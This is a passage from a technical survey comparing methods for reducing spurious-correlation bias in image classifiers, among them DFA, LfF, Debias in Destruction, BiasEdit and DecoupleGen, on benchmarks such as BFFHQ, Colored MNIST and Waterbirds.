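None of this tests DFR on BFFHQ, where it would face two difficulties. A balanced set drawn from the training data has at most 192 faces, and the last layer of a ResNet-18 could easily memorise them because it has 512 weights for each class. The encoder has also already trained on the 96 exceptions, the old women and young men, so its features for them may be misleadingly good. The developer would need new images of people in these two groups.

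But a developer who tunes DFA on labelled exceptions also needs some that are not in the training set. If the validation set has another 96, adding them to the training set would double the number of distinct exceptions, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment having more distinct exceptions helped a great deal. A fair comparison would test whether DFA makes better use of those images than DFR or resampling.

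### How much tuning is enough

*Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) first searched the same three learning rates and four L2 penalty strengths for every method, then tuned the settings specific to each method. It chose the settings by accuracy on an unbiased validation set. The method-specific searches differed in size, with three values tried for Group DRO's one setting and 12 combinations for another method's two settings.

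*Sebra* (2025) states that methods with and without bias labels in training both assume a small labelled validation set for tuning. Stating this is more honest than calling a method label-free, but the shared assumption makes the distinction between the two kinds of method less important than it sounds.

Using the same settings for every method avoids a hyperparameter search but may favour the methods those settings suit. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) tests seven debiasing algorithms on seven tabular datasets, rather than on images, and varies the batch size, learning rate and network design. It argues that using one standard setting, or averaging results over datasets, hides real differences between algorithms.

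*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tuned more thoroughly, searching separately for the best optimiser, learning rate, penalty and method-specific settings for every method on every dataset. The search took more than 10,000 hours of computing on data-centre graphics cards, which is over a year for a single card. When the paper tuned ordinary training for fairness, the L2 penalty had only a weak or inconsistent effect.

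### A fair comparison

No published experiment compares DFA or SelecMix with resampling and DFR on equal terms on all three benchmarks. One that did would have to meet these conditions:

1. Every method trains on the same image files, with the same encoder, the same image changes and the same starting point, whether random or pretrained. The researchers rerun every baseline and publish its settings.

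2. Every method gets the same number of trial runs. Thirty, the number that Hwang and colleagues gave Just Train Twice, would be a reasonable start. The search for ordinary training, resampling and LfF includes strong L2 penalties and early stopping.

3. A separate validation set chooses both the settings and the checkpoint, by the average of aligned and conflict accuracy. The test set plays no part until the end.

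4. The researchers compare methods at equal access to bias labels. With labels for the whole training set, the opponents are resampling and group DRO. With labels for a small validation set, they are DFR, tuned LfF and Just Train Twice, and each method may also train on that set once its settings are fixed. With no labels anywhere, the researchers fix all settings in advance on other datasets.

5. The paper reports aligned and conflict accuracy for each class, at the same checkpoint.

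6. There are enough runs to detect the difference in question. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, a reliable test for a 2-point difference takes about 16 runs per method. Most of these papers used three.

7. A control run keeps everything except the recombination. For DFA, C_i would receive only z_i and would train on the real images, with the exceptions given as much total weight as the real and swapped exceptions have together in the full method. For SelecMix, the selected image would appear just as often but without another face blended into it.

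## Datasets with weak, rare or no bias, 2024 and 2025

Even a fair comparison on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ would only show how the methods perform when at least 95% of the training examples fit the correlation. A developer without bias labels can't know whether a new dataset is that strongly biased. The correlation might be much weaker, affect only a few images, or not exist. A method meant for unknown biases should at least do no serious harm in those cases.

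Kuang and colleagues tested this in a study first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. LfF and DFA both did serious harm.

### Magnitude and prevalence

Kuang and colleagues measure bias separately for each value of the bias attribute. The *magnitude* of the bias for a value a is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the labels of the whole dataset and the labels of the examples with that value:

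$$\rho_a = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid b=a)}$$

It is zero if the value carries no information about the label. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of examples that have any value with a magnitude above some threshold θ:

$$\text{prevalence} = \sum_{a:\,\rho_a > \theta} P(b=a)$$

Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs, half labelled "man" and half labelled "woman". Only 400 of them show a skateboard, and 360 of those are of men. The magnitude for "skateboard" is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. Among the other 9,600 photographs, 48.3% are of men, which gives a magnitude of about 0.0006. Only the magnitude for "skateboard" exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04. In BFFHQ, "female" and "male" both have a magnitude of about 1.96, so the prevalence is 1.

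The 9,600 photographs without a skateboard are *bias-neutral*, Kuang and colleagues' term for examples with no biased value. The usual division into bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples does not cover them.

The older measure, H(y | b), records only how uncertain the label is, so it can miss a change in the label's distribution that the KL divergence detects. If 80% of all photographs show men but only 20% of those with a handbag do, knowing that there is a handbag reverses the odds but leaves the label exactly as uncertain.

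At a threshold of 0.1, the prevalence was 1 in the benchmarks but only 0.08 and 0.15 in two real datasets, COCO and COMPAS. COCO is a large set of internet photographs in which skateboards tend to appear with men. COMPAS contains the risk scores that a commercial algorithm gave to convicted criminals, and these scores correlate with race.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. If a bias attribute has two values and the rarer one makes up a share p of the examples, the more common value shifts the label probabilities only p/(1 − p) times as far as the rarer one does. In the skateboard example, the rarer value shifts them by 40 percentage points and the more common one by 0.04/0.96 of that, or 1.7 points. Both values can be strongly biased only if the attribute and the label split the data in nearly the same proportions. Kuang and colleagues show that even then, the more common value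 loses its bias as the split becomes more uneven; benchmark builders deliberately make the split even.

In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues note that heavy make-up and gender in CelebA follow the same pattern of bias as the benchmarks. Low bias prevalence may therefore be common in natural data, but it isn't universal, and a handful of datasets is too few to tell how common it is.

### LfF and DFA against ordinary training

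To see how the methods cope, Kuang and colleagues built new versions of Colored MNIST, with the colour in the background instead of the digit, and of Corrupted CIFAR-10. With *strong* bias, each of ten colours or corruptions goes with one class in 98% of cases, as in the usual benchmarks. With *weak* bias, that figure is 50%. With *rare* bias, one colour or corruption is tied to a class at 98% and the other nine are not tied to any. The scores are conflict accuracies, except that the unbiased rows give overall accuracy:

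| Dataset | Bias in training | ERM | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | strong | 48.54% | 65.62% | 68.29% |
| Colored MNIST | weak | 91.13% | 68.41% | 73.87% |
| Colored MNIST | rare | 85.25% | 57.98% | 66.52% |
| Colored MNIST | none | 94.14% | 70.19% | 75.24% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | strong | 29.37% | 35.30% | 36.04% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | weak | 62.50% | 55.03% | 55.45% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | rare | 55.85% | 47.70% | 52.48% |
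| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | none | 67.91% | 52.04% | 58.50% |

Both methods beat ordinary training only where the bias is strong. With weak bias on digits, DFA lost 17 points on the bias-conflicting images, the group it is designed to improve, and 13 points on the aligned images. The gap between the two groups grew from 6.6 points to 10.6, so by that measure DFA made the classifier more biased.

A developer would have trouble telling from ordinary validation accuracy whether DFA has harmed a classifier, because accuracy can fall either when a method removes a shortcut or when it damages the classifier. On a validation set that resembles the weakly biased training data, ordinary training would score about 94% and DFA about 79%, which would suggest that DFA is doing harm. On the strongly biased digits, the same check would show a larger gap, about 99% for ordinary training and 60% for DFA, even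 though DFA is the better method there on conflicting images.

The size of DFA's accuracy loss is uncertain. On strongly biased digits, DFA averaged 67.45% accuracy, 17 points below the result Lee and colleagues reported at the same conflict ratio. The corresponding gap for ordinary training was 12 points. The coloured backgrounds may be harder, but Kuang and colleagues also used a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Lee and colleagues used 0.01 for digits.

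Arora and Mazumder (2023) found much less harm in an earlier test, reported in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*. They proposed a method that blends probable exceptions with aligned images of the same class, and tested it and its rivals on nearly balanced data. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 50% exceptions, ordinary training scored 74.64%, LfF 71.79% and DFA 75.05%. With 40% exceptions, the scores were 72.99%, 71.26% and 73.72%. In Kuang and colleagues' weakly biased version, which also has 50% exceptions, DFA averaged 56.06% against 64.29% for ordinary training. The scores for ordinary training differ by about ten points between the two papers, so the images or the training settings must have differed too. LfF loses accuracy in both papers, but whether DFA does seems to depend on the set-up.

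### Low weights for neutral examples

Kuang and colleagues attribute the failure to the weight W, which both LfF and DFA use. W is low for images on which the auxiliary model does much better than the debiased one. This weighting helps only if the auxiliary model has learned nothing except the bias.

With rare bias, nine in ten digits have backgrounds that are little help in identifying them. The auxiliary model can classify these neutral images only by learning the shapes of digits, which it does because they are the majority. Its loss on them falls, so W gives them low weights, as it does aligned images, and the debiased model barely trains on the images that show most clearly what a digit looks like. Kuang and colleagues tracked the average weights on the rare-bias digits and found that the neutral images did get low weights.

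The formula for W makes this worse. If the auxiliary model gives the correct label of a neutral image a probability of 0.95 and the debiased model gives it 0.70, W is 0.13. If the debiased model's probability then falls to 0.30, its loss more than triples, but W drops to 0.04. The gradient with respect to the debiased model's output for the correct label, which is W(1 − p), falls from 0.038 to 0.029. Training therefore corrects the larger mistake less strongly than the smaller one, which may be why LfF loses 24 points on digits with no bias.

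The explanation fits the weakly biased sets less well. All ten colours in those sets are biased, and Kuang and colleagues count none of the images as neutral. They measured weights on a separate version with only five biased colours or corruptions, where neutral images again got too little weight. In the original version, the auxiliary model presumably learns digits because colour predicts the digit correctly only half the time.

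The swap probably did not cause the damage. DFA scored higher than LfF in all eight rows of the table, so swapping or the two-encoder network seems to reduce the damage. On unbiased data, randomly shuffling the bias vectors should do almost no harm, because it produces combinations that are already as common as any others.

### Destroying the target feature

Since the trouble starts when the auxiliary model learns the intrinsic attribute, Kuang and colleagues propose to make that attribute unlearnable. Their repair, Debias in Destruction, trains the auxiliary model on damaged images:

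$$L_b = \ell_b\big(f_b(T(x)), y\big)$$

Here f_b is the auxiliary model, ℓ_b is its usual loss, and T is a transformation that destroys the intrinsic attribute. For digits and objects, T cuts the picture into square patches and shuffles them. A 6 on a red background becomes scattered strokes on red, which removes the shape but keeps the colour. The auxiliary model then classifies neutral images poorly, so its loss on them and their weights stay high. The debiased model trains as before.

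These are average accuracies on balanced test sets, without and then with the repair:

| Dataset | Bias in training | ERM | LfF | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | strong | 53.38% | 64.59% → 68.00% | 67.45% → 70.51% |
| Colored MNIST | weak | 91.73% | 69.74% → 91.15% | 74.93% → 91.38% |
| Colored MNIST | rare | 89.82% | 63.35% → 89.12% | 72.18% → 88.99% |
| Colored MNIST | none | 94.14% | 70.19% → 93.18% | 75.24% → 92.24% |
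| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | strong | 35.43% | 39.04% → 41.55% | 39.51% → 42.80% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | weak | 64.29% | 55.44% → 62.78% | 56.06% → 61.98% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | rare | 65.05% | 54.15% → 63.06% | 54.53% → 61.61% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | none | 67.91% | 52.04% → 57.29% | 58.50% → 64.58% |

On unbiased digits, DFA regained 17 of the 19 points it had lost, while still swapping features. This is the best evidence that the auxiliary model and the weights caused most of the drop.

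But wherever the bias is weak, rare or absent, the repaired methods still have slightly lower average accuracy than ordinary training, and on unbiased Corrupted CIFAR-10 LfF remains more than 10 points behind. The repair mostly undoes harm caused by the methods themselves, though it did help on digits with rare bias. There, LfF's conflict accuracy rose to 90.54%, five points above ordinary training, although its accuracy on aligned images was 16 points lower.

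With strong bias, much of the gain also came from the aligned images. The repair raised DFA's accuracy on aligned digits from 59.89% to 83.65%, but its accuracy on conflicting digits rose by less than one point. Before the repair, DFA had overcorrected for the bias and was less accurate on aligned digits than on conflicting ones.

The results depend heavily on the choice of transformation. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with rare bias, LfF averaged 54.15% without the repair and 63.06% with patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Patches of 2, 4 or 16 pixels gave between 53.69% and 55.40%, shuffling single pixels gave 55.43%, and covering the centre of the picture gave 55.76% at best. Only the 8-pixel patches gave a large gain, and a developer without bias labels would have no obvious way to find that size.

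Kuang and colleagues argue that developers usually know what they want a classifier to recognise, and that the repair needs no information about the bias. The second claim is too optimistic, because T also has to leave the bias attribute intact, and one can't check that when the bias is unknown. If the label were colour and the bias attribute were shape, shuffling patches would destroy the shape and keep the colour, the reverse of what the method needs.

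The transformation also has to change with the task. For hair colour in CelebA, Kuang and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale, though blond hair still appears lighter than dark hair. For text, they shuffled the words, reasoning that meaning depends on word order while the biases come from single words. Faces labelled by age would be harder, because shuffled patches still contain wrinkles and grey hair, and they may lose the shape of the jaw, which helps to show gender. Kuang and colleagues did not report results on BFFHQ.

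### Photographs and text

On three datasets of more complex photographs, LfF and DFA had mixed results even before the repair:

| Method | BAR | NICO | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 35.32% | 42.61% | 56.53% |
| LfF | 37.73% → 41.07% | 51.69% → 54.49% | 50.02% → 54.49% |
| DFA | 59.11% → 63.03% | 39.73% → 56.28% | 56.75% → 68.04% |

DFA scored 24 points higher than ordinary training on BAR, a dataset of human actions, and 3 points lower on NICO, which shows animals in different surroundings. It matched ordinary training on Waterbirds. All three datasets have strong biases by design, so these results don't test the claim about natural data. The Waterbirds column is supposed to show worst-group accuracy, but it looks suspicious because LfF scored 50.02% with no variation over three runs. A classifier that gave every bird the same label would average 50% over the four groups, but its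 worst-group accuracy would be zero.

For naturally biased data, Kuang and colleagues tested only Just Train Twice (JTT), which does not use W. The scores are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | JTT with the repair | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 76.41% | 73.02% | 75.73% | 78.67% |
| CivilComments | 50.87% | 59.49% | 65.90% | 80.20% |
| CelebA | 45.56% | 73.13% | 81.63% | 91.49% |

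CivilComments contains online comments labeled "toxic" or "non-toxic", and the bias attribute is whether a comment mentions groups such as Muslims or women. JTT helped on this dataset and on CelebA without any repair, which is in tension with the paper's claim that existing methods can't handle real-world biases. It did harm only on MultiNLI. These results don't show how DFA would perform on any of the three datasets.

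### What the two measures leave out

Magnitude and prevalence depend only on counts of labels and attributes. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) criticises measures of this kind, though it discusses mutual information rather than magnitude or prevalence. Such measures ignore how easily a network learns the bias attribute and the label. For example, a network that receives only grey images cannot exploit colour, however strongly colour correlates with the label.

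When Nam and colleagues swapped digit and colour as the target and bias attributes, the magnitude and prevalence of the bias hardly changed, but the correlation harmed the classifier in only one of the two setups. Kuang and colleagues assume that the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target.

Bell and colleagues propose a statistic that depends on the network:

$$K = \log\frac{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y_w \mid X_w, M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}$$

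X_w and Y_w are the images and labels of the worst test group, M_ERM is a network from ordinary training, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with every group reweighted to count equally. A high K means that reweighting makes the correct labels of the worst group much more probable, so the correlation was a large part of the difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds. For the text datasets, it was 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI, but these values are not comparable with those for images because they come from a different network. The negative value is consistent with JTT's failure on MultiNLI, and Bell and colleagues conclude that the dataset is not a valid test of methods against spurious correlations.

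Computing K requires bias labels to define the groups. A developer with those labels could simply reweight the training examples, and reweighting, resampling and group DRO were among the most consistent of the 22 methods that Bell and colleagues compared. They also examined Dollar Street, a dataset of photographs of household objects from around the world, on which networks do worse for some regions. K was low there, and the methods their selection rules picked all scored between 58.65% and 59.25% on the worst region. Removing a spurious correlation may be the wrong remedy for a natural disparity like this one.

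At the threshold of 0.1 that Kuang and colleagues used for COCO and COMPAS, the weakly biased digits have a prevalence of 1, as in the ordinary benchmarks, because each colour has a magnitude of about 0.37. The same is true of the rare-bias digits if all ten colours are equally common. When nearly every 6 is on red, a blue background is strong evidence against a 6. This gives blue a magnitude of about 0.29, so the supposedly neutral images would all count as biased.

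## Generating and editing images with pretrained models, 2025 and 2026

Most of the methods so far have to learn the difference between age and gender from the biased training set. This includes the image generators in BiaSwap and *Diffusing DeBias*, which were trained on the same faces as the classifier. Captioned photographs from across the internet show plenty of old women, so a developer whose training set has too few could use a model trained on those photographs to generate more.

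Seo and colleagues do this in BiasEdit with two pretrained models, neither of which needs further training. A vision-language model describes pictures in words, and a statistical test on the descriptions picks out the bias attribute, so the developer doesn't have to know it in advance. A text-guided image editor changes pictures according to written instructions.

### Finding the bias in a list of keywords

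The vision-language model, LLaVA, turns each training image into a set of keywords, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses" for a photograph of a doctor. For every class c and keyword a, BiasEdit counts n_c(a), the number of images in the class that have the keyword. It then keeps only the keywords that make the class more likely than it is in the whole training set:

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{n_c(a)}{\sum_{l} n_l(a)} > P(c)$$

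From these, it selects the keyword that has the highest mutual information with the class:

$$\mathrm{MI}(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a)$$

Z_c is 1 if an image belongs to class c and 0 if it doesn't, W_a is 1 if the image has keyword a and 0 if it doesn't, and H is entropy. The result is how many bits of uncertainty about the class are removed, on average, by knowing whether an image has the keyword.

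Suppose a training set has 500 young and 500 old faces, and the keywords come out like this:

| Keyword | Young faces | Old faces | Share young | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 480 | 10 | 98% | 0.81 bits |
| man | 5 | 490 | 1% | 0.89 bits |
| dress | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0.11 bits |
| snacks | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.001 bits |

For the class "young", the keyword "man" fails the first test, and "woman" does much better than "dress" and "snacks" on the second. For "old", only "man" passes the first test.

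Both tests are necessary. On BFFHQ, Seo and colleagues found that the first test alone gave the keywords "snacks" and "brazil". "Snacks" looked like a perfect sign of youth because one young person happened to be eating. Mutual information alone gave "man" for both classes, because with two classes, a keyword that helps identify old people also helps identify young ones. Together, the tests gave "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones.

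Neither test excludes the intrinsic attribute. For young faces, the keyword "young" would pass the first test and might well do better than "woman" on the second. BiasEdit therefore removes the keyword that names the class before selecting.

An earlier tool, B2T, looks for keywords among the images that a classifier gets wrong. This works poorly when the training set has no exceptions to the bias. With such a training set, its top keywords for BFFHQ were "glasses" for young faces and "jugglings" for old ones.

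### Editing the gender or the age

BiasEdit uses the image editor Step1X-Edit to make two new pictures from each training image. A *bias edit* changes the bias attribute and keeps the class. For example, BiasEdit instructs the editor to turn a young woman into a young man and leave everything else unchanged, and the new picture keeps the label "young". A *target edit* changes the class and keeps the bias attribute, so the same young woman becomes an old woman with the label "old". If there are more than two classes, BiasEdit picks the new class at random.

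An ordinary classifier then trains on the originals and the edits. If every edit works, two thirds of this training set are exceptions. On BFFHQ, two in three women would be old, which is a mild bias in the opposite direction.

Seo and colleagues tested each part on training sets from which they had removed every real exception. These are averages of aligned and conflict accuracy, at checkpoints chosen by ordinary validation accuracy:

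| Training images | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only (ERM) | 50.26% | 68.64% | 58.67% | 58.42% |
| Originals and pictures generated from text | 69.05% | 62.02% | 61.79% | 62.02% |
| Originals and bias edits | 94.40% | 78.93% | 73.38% | 66.87% |
| Originals and target edits | 63.10% | 75.46% | 68.97% | 72.02% |
| Originals and both kinds of edit (BiasEdit) | 93.95% | 80.70% | 77.98% | 74.88% |
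| Random sample of the BiasEdit set, at the original size | 92.70% | 80.33% | 73.10% | 74.07% |

BiasEdit beat ERM by 12 to 44 points and also beat all seven other methods in the comparison. The closest were DeNetDM, which exploits differences in network depth and scored 74.10% on BFFHQ, and SelecMix, which scored 69.44% on Waterbirds.

On BFFHQ, conflict accuracy rose from 37.96% to 62.46%, while aligned accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The resulting classifier relied more on age than on gender. Its chance of predicting "old" rose by an average of 61 percentage points when an old face replaced a young one of the same gender, and by 36 points when a man replaced a woman of the same age. For ERM, these two figures were nearly reversed.

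The extra images help little just by making the training set larger. A random third of the BiasEdit set, which is no larger than the original training set, did almost as well as the full set on every dataset except Dogs & Cats, where it scored nearly 5 points lower.

On digits, nearly all of the gain came from bias edits, presumably because recolouring a 7 is easier than turning it into a convincing 3. On Waterbirds, however, changing the bird helped more than changing the background.

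The second row of the table compares editing with generation. Seo and colleagues had LLaVA write a caption for each image, changed the attribute in the caption and gave the result to a text-to-image generator. The BFFHQ average was more than 6 points lower than with ERM. The Waterbirds scores are identical to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error. Seo and colleagues point out that captions leave out things like pose and camera angle, so the generated pictures differ from the dataset in unintended ways. Edits start from real faces and keep most of each one, which preserves the variety in the aligned majority that recombination was supposed to exploit.

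BiasEdit's advantage over ERM shrinks when the training set contains real exceptions. On BFFHQ, it was 12 points with no exceptions, 7 with 1% and 2.5 with 5%.

Once LLaVA has tagged every face as "woman" or "man", the developer has approximate bias labels for the whole training set and could use them for resampling or group DRO, without editing any images. With 5% exceptions, this might work just as well as editing. Seo and colleagues ran only baselines that work without bias labels, so their results don't show whether it does.

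### Where the missing information comes from

If all the young people in a training set are women and all the old people are men, the images alone can't show whether the classes stand for age or for gender. BiasEdit can distinguish the two cases because it also uses the class names. If the classes are called "young" and "old", it discards the keyword "young" and selects "woman". If the same classes are called "woman" and "man", it discards "woman" and probably selects a keyword related to youth. The editor can produce the same picture of an old woman in both cases, but the picture will be labelled "old" in the first training set and "woman" in the second.

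This would not work if the classes were called "A" and "B", because there would be no descriptive class name to discard and no way to specify what the editor should preserve.

The editor's pretraining supplies the rest. It has to know how age looks in women, including that they rarely have grey beards.

This outside knowledge makes the comparison with DFA or SelecMix uneven. It also suggests another baseline, in which LLaVA classifies each test face as young or old with no training set. Seo and colleagues do not report how accurate this would be. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, give the usual reason for training a small classifier anyway, which is that many applications have too little memory and computing power for a large model. That is a good reason, but it would still be useful to know how much less accurate the small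 classifier is than LLaVA, which helped to make its training data.

### When the keyword is wrong

BiasEdit always selects a keyword for every class, however weak the correlation. In an unbiased set of faces, "woman" would be unrelated to age, and the best remaining keyword for "old" might be "wrinkles" or "grey hair". BiasEdit removes only the class name from its list of keywords, so these would remain. The editor would then smooth out the wrinkles in a picture that keeps the label "old". The results of LfF and DFA on unbiased data are a reason to test this, but the benchmark training sets that Seo and colleagues used are all at least 95% aligned.

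Their results on digits suggest that the danger is real. With 1% exceptions, the top keywords for 0 were "red", "black" and "circle", and those for 1 were "orange", "black" and "thin". "Circle" and "thin" describe the digits' shapes. Colour ranked above shape because it was so strongly correlated with the digit.

Some biases are also hard to put into words. Seo and colleagues concede that the subtle colour differences in Colored MNIST are not easy to describe. A vision-language model's descriptions might never include the metal token on an X-ray scan from a particular hospital, and BiasEdit cannot find a bias that the descriptions omit. Seo and colleagues did not test on Corrupted CIFAR-10, which would have been informative because its biases are kinds of blur and noise.

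Having several biases at once is less of a problem for BiasEdit. In a version of CelebA where smiling correlates with being both female and young, the top two keywords for "smiling" were "female" and "young". BiasEdit reached 63.41% on the worst group, compared with 46.90% for ERM and 53.75% for DFA.

People can sometimes recognise a bias that keywords would not capture. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) uses classifiers that score an image on a list of concepts and then predict the label from those scores. The paper tests two such models. In PIP-Net, each concept is a group of similar image patches, so users can reject a patch of bamboo behind a bird without naming it. In Post-hoc CBM, the concepts are words. Six graduate students marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task.

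Their method, CBDebug, treats an image's scores on the rejected concepts as its bias labels v. It shuffles the class labels y to make a second dataset in which y and v are unrelated, and trains a small model to estimate the probability η that a pair (y, v) comes from the shuffled data. Each image gets the weight

$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} \approx \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}$$

With perfect gender labels on BFFHQ, this would be about 0.5 for an aligned face and 100 for an exception. Ordinary reweighting uses the same ratio, 199, to balance the dataset.

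CBDebug then alters some of the images with low weights. For PIP-Net, it pastes in patches of the rejected concepts. For Post-hoc CBM, it blends in a picture of a rejected concept at 25% strength. For example, it might add bamboo to an image of a waterbird on water and keep the image's label. This is closer to SelecMix than to BiasEdit, since no model redraws the scene.

Enouen and Galhotra also tested the weights and the altered images separately. These are worst-group accuracies:

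| Model and dataset | Original model | Reweighting only | Altered images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.2% | 75.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 87.3% | 86.3% | 89.3% |

The combination did best in three of the four rows. In the other, reweighting produced the entire gain and the altered images slightly reduced it. The same thing happened on Waterbirds and CelebA when a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, instead of the students, marked the concepts. But the scores on Waterbirds with Post-hoc CBM varied by about 15 points between sessions, so a 4-point difference there means very little.

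Part of that variation may come from the users. When two students judged the same Post-hoc CBM model, their average agreement was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift. For PIP-Net's image patches, average agreement was 97.9% and 82.4%.

### When the edit is wrong

Even with the right keyword, an editing model may change attributes other than the intended one. When it turns a young woman into a man, it may also change the person's apparent age, as Jung and colleagues' generator probably did, which would make the label "young" less reliable. Seo and colleagues report no check for this on BFFHQ.

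Twenty-two participants rated 80 web photographs of doctors and nurses that BiasEdit had edited, from a dataset where the bias attribute is gender. On average, they gave the edits 4.1 out of 5 for making the intended change and 4.3 for preserving everything else. On this dataset, BiasEdit raised conflict accuracy from 43.98% to 53.08% but lowered aligned accuracy from 92.42% to 88.34%, so the average of the two rose by only 2.5 points. Despite the high ratings, the classifier gained much less from the edits here than on the benchmarks.

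Edits are harder still when objects interact. Liang and colleagues want classifiers to recognise objects outside their usual context, such as skis without a skier. If an editor masks out the skier and fills the gap, the skis may hang in the air. Making the picture believable means repositioning the skis and redrawing most of the scene.

DecoupleGen fine-tunes an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2, separately on each training photograph. The generator learns a new word for each of three masked regions: the object (say, a handbag), its usual companion (a person) and the background. One loss term makes it reconstruct each region from its word, and another confines its attention for each word to the matching region. The method then prompts the generator for the handbag against the same background, with no person or with a dog instead. It discards images in which a segmentation model, which labels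 the objects in a picture, still detects the companion.

The main test used COCO, where several objects can appear in one photograph. The scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't:

| Training | Generated images | Object without its usual companion | Object with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 24.10% | 64.80% |
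| Tenfold loss weight on the exceptions | none | 28.21% | 59.89% |
| Masking and filling in | 18,000 | 25.34% | 64.77% |
| Text-to-image with classifier feedback | 18,000 | 25.55% | 65.01% |
| DecoupleGen | 18,000 | 27.20% | 65.56% |
| DecoupleGen | 96,000 | 29.52% | 66.43% |

With 18,000 generated images, DecoupleGen did worse on uncommon combinations than reweighting, which simply multiplies the loss on those examples by ten. It needed 96,000 images to beat reweighting, and then by only 1.3 points. Its main advantage is on the common combinations, where it gained 1.6 points and reweighting lost nearly 5.

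Results for the exceptions were similar on PASCAL, a smaller collection of photographs. Reweighting reached 63.00%, and DecoupleGen reached 61.49% with 2,000 images and 64.26% with 8,000. On this dataset, though, DecoupleGen was also slightly worse than ordinary training on the common combinations.

On NICO, which shows 60 kinds of object in six surroundings, DecoupleGen raised worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2%. Group DRO reached 37.8%, and retraining the last layer with balanced classes reached 43.3%. Text-to-image generation with feedback from a classifier also reached 49.2%, so DecoupleGen's personalised generator had no clear advantage on pictures of single objects. Plain text-to-image generation reached only 33.5%, despite adding 229,000 pictures.

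The generator also has its own biases. DecoupleGen's pictures showed handbags with people much less often than the originals did, but they introduced new pairings, such as wine glasses with dining tables. Liang and colleagues suspect that these come from the generator's pretraining. Developers who remove a correlation this way should recount the keywords afterwards to check for new correlations.

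These methods also require a lot of computation. DecoupleGen fine-tunes in two stages of 300 steps for each COCO photograph, so 18,000 photographs would take about 11 million steps. BiasEdit avoids fine-tuning but needs two edits per image, or around 38,000 for BFFHQ. The editing uses about 50 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre graphics card, whereas the classifier trains on an ordinary gaming card. Seo and colleagues do not report how long an edit takes, but at ten seconds each, the edits would take more than four days.

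### Balanced training sets from a diffusion model

A developer who already has bias labels can generate images for each group directly, without searching for keywords. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared four ways to do this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The simplest uses prompts alone, such as a request for a photo of a waterbird on land. The second fine-tunes the generator on each group with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small number of added weights. The third uses DreamBooth, which trains the generator to associate a made-up word with whatever a set of pictures has in common. The fourth sorts each group into clusters of similar images and trains a separate DreamBooth model on each cluster.

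Each route produces 5,000 images per group. A filter keeps the 75% that best match the class description and the group's real images. Basu and colleagues train a classifier on only these synthetic images, then retrain only its last layer on all the real images.

They used the ordinary datasets and versions in which 99.9% of the training images are aligned. In the severe versions, the fine-tuned generators have to make blond men after training on blond women. These are worst-group accuracies, with gender as the label and age as the bias attribute on UTKFace:

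| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% aligned | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% aligned | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 29.0% | 47.8% | 31.7% | 74.3% | 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 23.5% | 88.9% | 27.2% | 81.6% | 30.5% |
| Prompts alone | 74.6% | 69.9% | 76.4% | 77.1% | 62.0% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 86.5% | 61.5% | 82.3% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 64.5% |
| DreamBooth | 89.3% | 82.4% | 82.1% | 78.8% | 57.9% | 66.9% |
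| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1% | 84.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 60.5% |

On the ordinary datasets, group DRO always scores highest. Plain resampling also does well. Sagawa and colleagues got 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA by sampling equally from each group, with the same ERM scores as a baseline. Clustered DreamBooth, which used several fine-tuned generators and 20,000 synthetic pictures, reached 88.1% and 84.1%, less than one point higher on each dataset.

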